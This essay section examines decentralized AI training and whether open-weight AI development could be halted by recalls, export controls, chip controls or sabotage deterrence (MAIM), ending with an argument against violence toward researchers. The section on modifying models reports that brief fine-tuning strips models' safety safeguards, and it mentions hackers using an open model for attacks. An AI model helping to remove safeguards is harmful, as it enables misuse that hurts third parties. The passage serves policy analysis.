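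### Training a model over the internet

In decentralized training, people in many places train one model together, using computers linked over the ordinary internet. It is the closest thing to leaderless production because it doesn't need a data center.

The usual way to split up training is to give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different portion of the text. After each step, the groups exchange their proposed corrections to the parameters, called gradients, to keep the copies identical. This exchange is quick inside a data center, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

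DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets computers train a model together while rarely exchanging updates. Each computer, or node, starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps. It then sends the other nodes the total change in its parameters. The nodes average these changes, update the shared model, and start the next round from the new version.

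For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange sends 20 gigabytes from each node, which takes about 44 minutes at 60 megabits per second. If the nodes exchanged after every step, each would send 200 terabytes over a run of 10,000 steps. Exchanging every 100 steps cuts this to 2 terabytes, and storing each number in one byte instead of two halves that to 1 terabyte.

The startup Prime Intellect used these settings, with 100 local steps and one-byte numbers, to train the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 in 2024. Based on the figures in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), its nodes computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then took about 8 minutes to exchange results, so they spent a little under a fifth of their time communicating.

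Newer methods reduce the traffic further by having nodes send only the largest changes and carry the rest over to the next exchange. Nodes can also send one part of the model while they keep training, which avoids much of the waiting. Epoch AI thinks that combining such techniques would allow much larger training runs over the internet than anyone has yet attempted, though few people have tested them together at scale.

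The main drawback is that the copies drift apart while the nodes work alone. Epoch AI cites experiments by Charles and colleagues in which a run on eight nodes needed 1.5 times as much computing power as a run on one node to get the same result. If every eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 nodes, which is about 4.4 such increases, would need roughly six times as much (1.5^4.4), though that is a large extrapolation from eight nodes.

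*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) draws on the same experiments but is more optimistic, noting that the method sometimes beats ordinary training and works better with larger models. The two readings are compatible, since the method also works worse with more nodes. It copes well when contributors drop out, which matters if they are volunteers.

### The largest runs and who organized them

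The largest well-documented training run over the open internet produced a 72-billion-parameter model, which Covenant AI trained on its Templar network. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* describes the run as permissionless, meaning that contributors did not need approval to join, and reports that the model beat INTELLECT-1 on all four tests it compares. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the contributors as "trustless peers", meaning that they do not need to trust one another for the training to work.

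Both models trained on about a trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Epoch AI's figure for INTELLECT-1 equals six operations per parameter per token, and applying the same rule to the Covenant model gives the second row below. The other figures are Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

| Model | Where it trained | Operations | Compared with INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
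| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 1 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Over the internet | about 4.3 × 10²³ | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | One company | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 70 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | One company | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1,100 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | One company | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8,300 |

Epoch AI wrote in late 2025 that the largest decentralized models had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest frontier models. The table suggests a similar gap between Covenant-72B and Grok 4, but a leading open-weight model used only about ten times as much computing as Covenant-72B. Decentralized models still perform poorly. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its capabilities index, where the original GPT-4 scores 126. A small Qwen model from around the same time, trained with about as much computing, scores about the same as INTELLECT-1, so most of the weakness seems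 to come from the size of the training run, not from decentralized training.

Some larger models have come from more closely managed setups. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a 107-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection between whole clusters of chips rather than volunteers' machines. In 2026 Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using 236 times less bandwidth than the standard method, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents that work, which teams inside Google carried out. A single owner can therefore stop a training run even when it is spread across a continent.

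The computation used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates held. It doubts they will, because the organizers would need far more computers than anyone has yet persuaded people to share. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough power to carry out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the number used to train GPT-4. A network as expensive as Bitcoin's could support a run larger than Grok 4's, but Bitcoin pays its contributors, and a training network would need a way to pay them too.

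A company organized each of the large training runs conducted over the internet. Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Nous Research, which trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience, each set up a network for contributors to join. Somebody also has to choose the model's design, its data and when to stop training, and contributors who only lend computers do not make those choices. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes to improve a model's reasoning, but the run started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained. Prime Intellect returned to a centralized setup for the larger INTELLECT-3.

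Pluralis Research has gone furthest in splitting up the model itself. It divides the layers among participants' computers, so none has to be large enough for the whole model, and it has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way with volunteers. Each contributor holds only a fragment of the model and could not carry on alone if the others left. Pluralis designed the model and the method, and its volunteers would need its software, or a copy of it, to train another model.

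## Whether open AI development could be stopped by removing people or organizations

Hobbyists adapt open models without asking permission, and volunteers have helped train a few models over the internet. One could therefore argue, in Beam's style, that open AI development has no leaders, that movements without leaders survive the loss of their prominent members, and that removing people or organizations could not stop it.

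Writers on AI policy make parts of this argument. According to the technology blog Educated Guesswork, it isn't practical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing AI, because they can run open models that are already powerful enough for many purposes. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that decentralized training makes AI projects harder to disrupt because they depend less on particular buildings. But nobody seems to have applied the research on militant leadership to AI, so the comparison is untested.

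The argument also confuses an organization with a movement, as people did in the dispute about al-Qaeda. "Open AI development" covers both the hobbyists and the companies whose models they adapt. "Stopped" could mean recalling models that are already public, keeping people from modifying them, or preventing anyone from publishing the next strong base model.

### Recalling published models

Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Closing the company or arresting everyone who worked on the model would not delete the copies other people have downloaded.

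In this respect weights resemble al-Awlaki's lectures or Terrorgram's manuals, but copying preserves more of the weights' value. A copied model performs as well as the original and can be run without its developers' skill, whereas someone who reads a manual may still lack the practical skill to use it.

A copy of a model needs a computer big enough to run it. Kimi K2 takes up about a terabyte, far more than a home computer can handle, so most people who want a model of that size pay a company to run it. A government could order the companies within its borders to stop running such models, and could order Hugging Face to take the files down if the site fell under its laws. Most of these companies would probably obey. People would still use the small models that fit on a laptop, which account for most downloads.

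A recall would therefore mostly affect people who obey the law. In October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Hackers who have the weights would not delete them just because a government told them to. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could carry out a ban on open weights at all. A government could probably make a banned model rare in business, but it could not eliminate the model.

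A released model cannot be recalled, but some of its risks shrink as it ages. Hackers with a two-year-old model, for example, will face defenders with newer ones. This helps only where the harm depends on one side having a better model than the other. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become safer when a better model appeared.

### Keeping people from modifying models

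Modifying a model takes little money or equipment. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, confirmed that a few dozen training examples could remove a model's safeguards within minutes, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The institute concluded that existing techniques did not adequately prevent such tampering. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but that if a little further training of an existing model is enough to produce a dangerous ability, governments might get no early warning and be unable to prevent it.

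The comparison with leaderless resistance works best here, since no single modifier is essential to the rest. Modifiers can also learn from one another in public, whereas Beam's phantom cells have nobody to teach them, and a failed attempt wastes a few hours of a modifier's time rather than leading to prison.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues against restricting open weights because safeguards can easily be removed from some closed models too, so the restriction would leave much of the problem in place. Fine-tuning removed them from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. This shows that keeping weights private is not enough, but it does give the developer more control. OpenAI can inspect the examples its customers submit, close an account, or withdraw the model, while nobody can do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer.

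Developers have more influence before they publish a model. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some cyberattack functions from Hy4 before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Others can quickly remove a published model's habit of refusing requests, but teaching it an ability it lacks should take longer. How much longer depends on how thoroughly the developer removed the ability.

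### Preventing the next base model

The few companies that can train a strong base model and choose to give it away are somewhat like al-Qaeda's Afghan camps, because they provide what most participants could not produce themselves. If they all stopped releasing models, people would keep adapting the ones they had, but open models would fall further behind closed ones.

Removing individuals would do little to stop open AI development. Staff who leave a company take their skills to another, and anyone can continue ("fork") open-source code whose maintainers have stopped work. Removing a single company would not do much either, because others also release models. Amazon published its Ergo model only four weeks after Moonshot released stronger weights. Open models are most vulnerable to a decision that affects many producers at once, which governments are best placed to make.

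China matters most here because its companies make most of the strongest open models. In a July 2026 speech, its president, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source and also for security and "controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He disagrees with observers who concluded that Beijing would back open releases whatever the risk.

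In October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft covers models that meet thresholds such as 10²⁶ computing operations, two trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. The draft excludes services that foreigners use through a website or app, so a company could keep selling access to a model abroad even when it could not freely publish the weights.

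The computing threshold would affect few existing open models. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 is about one twenty-fourth of the threshold, and Kimi K2 has half as many parameters as the draft specifies. The ranking could matter much more if a high place alone is enough to bring a model under the controls, because Chinese companies would then need approval for the models foreigners want most. The rule would slow the supply of new base models, but older and weaker models would remain available.

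Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft rules as a sign that Beijing wants everyone to know it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. Companies seem to have responded. By mid-November, while the rules were still only a proposal, Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of some earlier models, so its reasons may have been partly commercial.

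If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the best new open models would probably come from American and French companies. Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi, which suggests that open models would be set back by months rather than years. But American releases are also uncertain. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes them as voluntary, one-off events that other developers cannot plan around. If both American and Chinese companies stopped, little would replace their models soon, because decentralized training still produces much weaker ones.

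### Controls on chips, hosts and developers

Governments can try to limit who trains strong models by restricting exports of advanced chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* favors controls on computing power over restrictions on the circulation of weights, because training and running large models both require computing power. Few companies can make advanced chips, and officials can track these physical objects in ways they cannot track files. Khawam likewise thinks export controls on open models can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

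Chip controls do nothing about models that already exist, and they limit new ones less as the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls. They delay new models, which is valuable if governments use the time to prepare.

Governments could also place duties on developers, such as testing, before they publish a model, how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Duties on companies that run open models for customers would reach many users of the largest models. But anyone with servers can run public weights, so some customers would move to hosts in other countries, and those with their own servers would be unaffected.

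Restricting open models has a drawback that closing a terrorist camp does not. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the research group fast.ai, warned that restrictions would leave the most powerful technology to groups rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it. This objection is serious against a ban on all open weights but weaker against a requirement to test models before release, although expensive tests would favor large companies.

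Policy can also support open development. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American companies legal protection to cooperate on security, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid, if they agree to release capable open models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. If Congress adopted something like this, open development would depend more on the state and would be harder to interrupt by accident.

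### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The most controversial proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. They think a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate every other country, so its rivals would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed. If every government knows this, none can expect to win by racing ahead. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

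MAIM concerns states and very large projects. To keep terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, the proposal relies on limiting their access to capable models and chips. One of its authors apparently replied to Wildeford and Delaney, in a comment under their article, that governments would have less reason for sabotage if they were confident that the gap between them would stay small. A company that publishes its best model keeps the gap small by giving the model to every government at once, but it also gives the model to the criminals whom the rest of the strategy is supposed to keep from getting it.

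Critics doubt that governments could detect the AI development they were supposed to deter. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that at least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and that a rival would have to watch all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that AI tools could eventually help verify what smaller or more scattered projects were doing, but such tools do not exist yet. Open models, however, make spying easier because anyone can examine them.

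Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground. Decentralized training has so far been small in scale, which supports their argument. Their argument is weaker when someone makes a dangerous model by modifying a public one, because that doesn't require such a data center.

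A second criticism resembles the debate over decapitation. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would only delay a project, since developers can return to an earlier saved version and start again. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, so it has no obvious reason to underrate a method of stopping it. In exercises where players represented the United States and China, the two sides often sabotaged each other and carried on more slowly. These were games, and MIRI admits that the sample is small. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, where governments could see what was happening.

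Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals wreck it, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply defends a more modest aim than preventing superintelligence. They argue that the threat would still be useful, because a government determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection and reveal its intentions.

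Other RAND analysts prefer not to rely on sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance. Neither plan requires a government to find every developer, so both are better suited to a world of open models. Educated Guesswork similarly recommends dealing with the effects of everyday misuse, since governments cannot control who has the models.

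### Where the comparison with militancy breaks down

Most open developers are companies or individuals working lawfully under their own names. They have offices, bank accounts, contracts and customers, so a government that objects to their work can contact them. Because they have no need to hide, they avoid most of the limits that secrecy puts on militant networks. Working openly makes them more productive than leaderless movements, but also easier to regulate.

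Open development therefore meets some of the four premises behind the immunity claim much better than others. People who modify models choose their own projects and find their own means, and published weights outlast their makers. The companies that train base models also choose their own projects, but they depend on investors and chip suppliers. The premise that cells do not know one another hardly applies, because the work is public.

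Militants and open AI developers also have different motives. Killing the leader of a militant movement can make him a martyr for its cause. Many companies publish models because it is good for business, and they may stop when it no longer is. Governments can influence such decisions with subsidies, contracts and licenses, which would not work on someone like the Bratislava gunman. A government may also want more open models, as Xi's speech and the Manhattan Institute's plan suggest.

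### Violence against researchers

None of this justifies violence against the people who build AI models. Killing or injuring a researcher is a crime in every country. In wartime, the law forbids attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and training or publishing a general-purpose model does not count as direct participation. Outside war, a government that kills a researcher abroad violates that person's right to life and the other country's sovereignty.

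Killing a researcher to stop open AI development would be wrong whatever the law said. Someone who trains or publishes a model has attacked nobody. Most people who use it will do nothing harmful, and those who do harm are responsible for their own choices. Killing the researcher would punish an innocent person for what strangers might do. If the prediction of harm is sound, governments can regulate the model, the chips or the company, and courts can review those decisions.

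Violence would also fail to stop open AI development, because copies of published models would survive and other companies would employ people with the same skills. Developers who feared for their lives would probably work in secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether their models were safe.

Writers who consider the use of force focus on states and data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. MIRI's paper cites a 2023 TIME article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international moratorium and said its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He was describing how governments might enforce an agreement, but people work in data centers, so the objection to killing civilians applies there too. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people now regard training AI as legitimate and missile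 strikes on data centers as "beyond the pale". Hendrycks and Khoja expect that norm to change as governments come to see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and they regard sabotage in such a case as self-defense. Even if they are right, their argument covers a state's bid for total power and does not justify harming a person who publishes a model for others to use.
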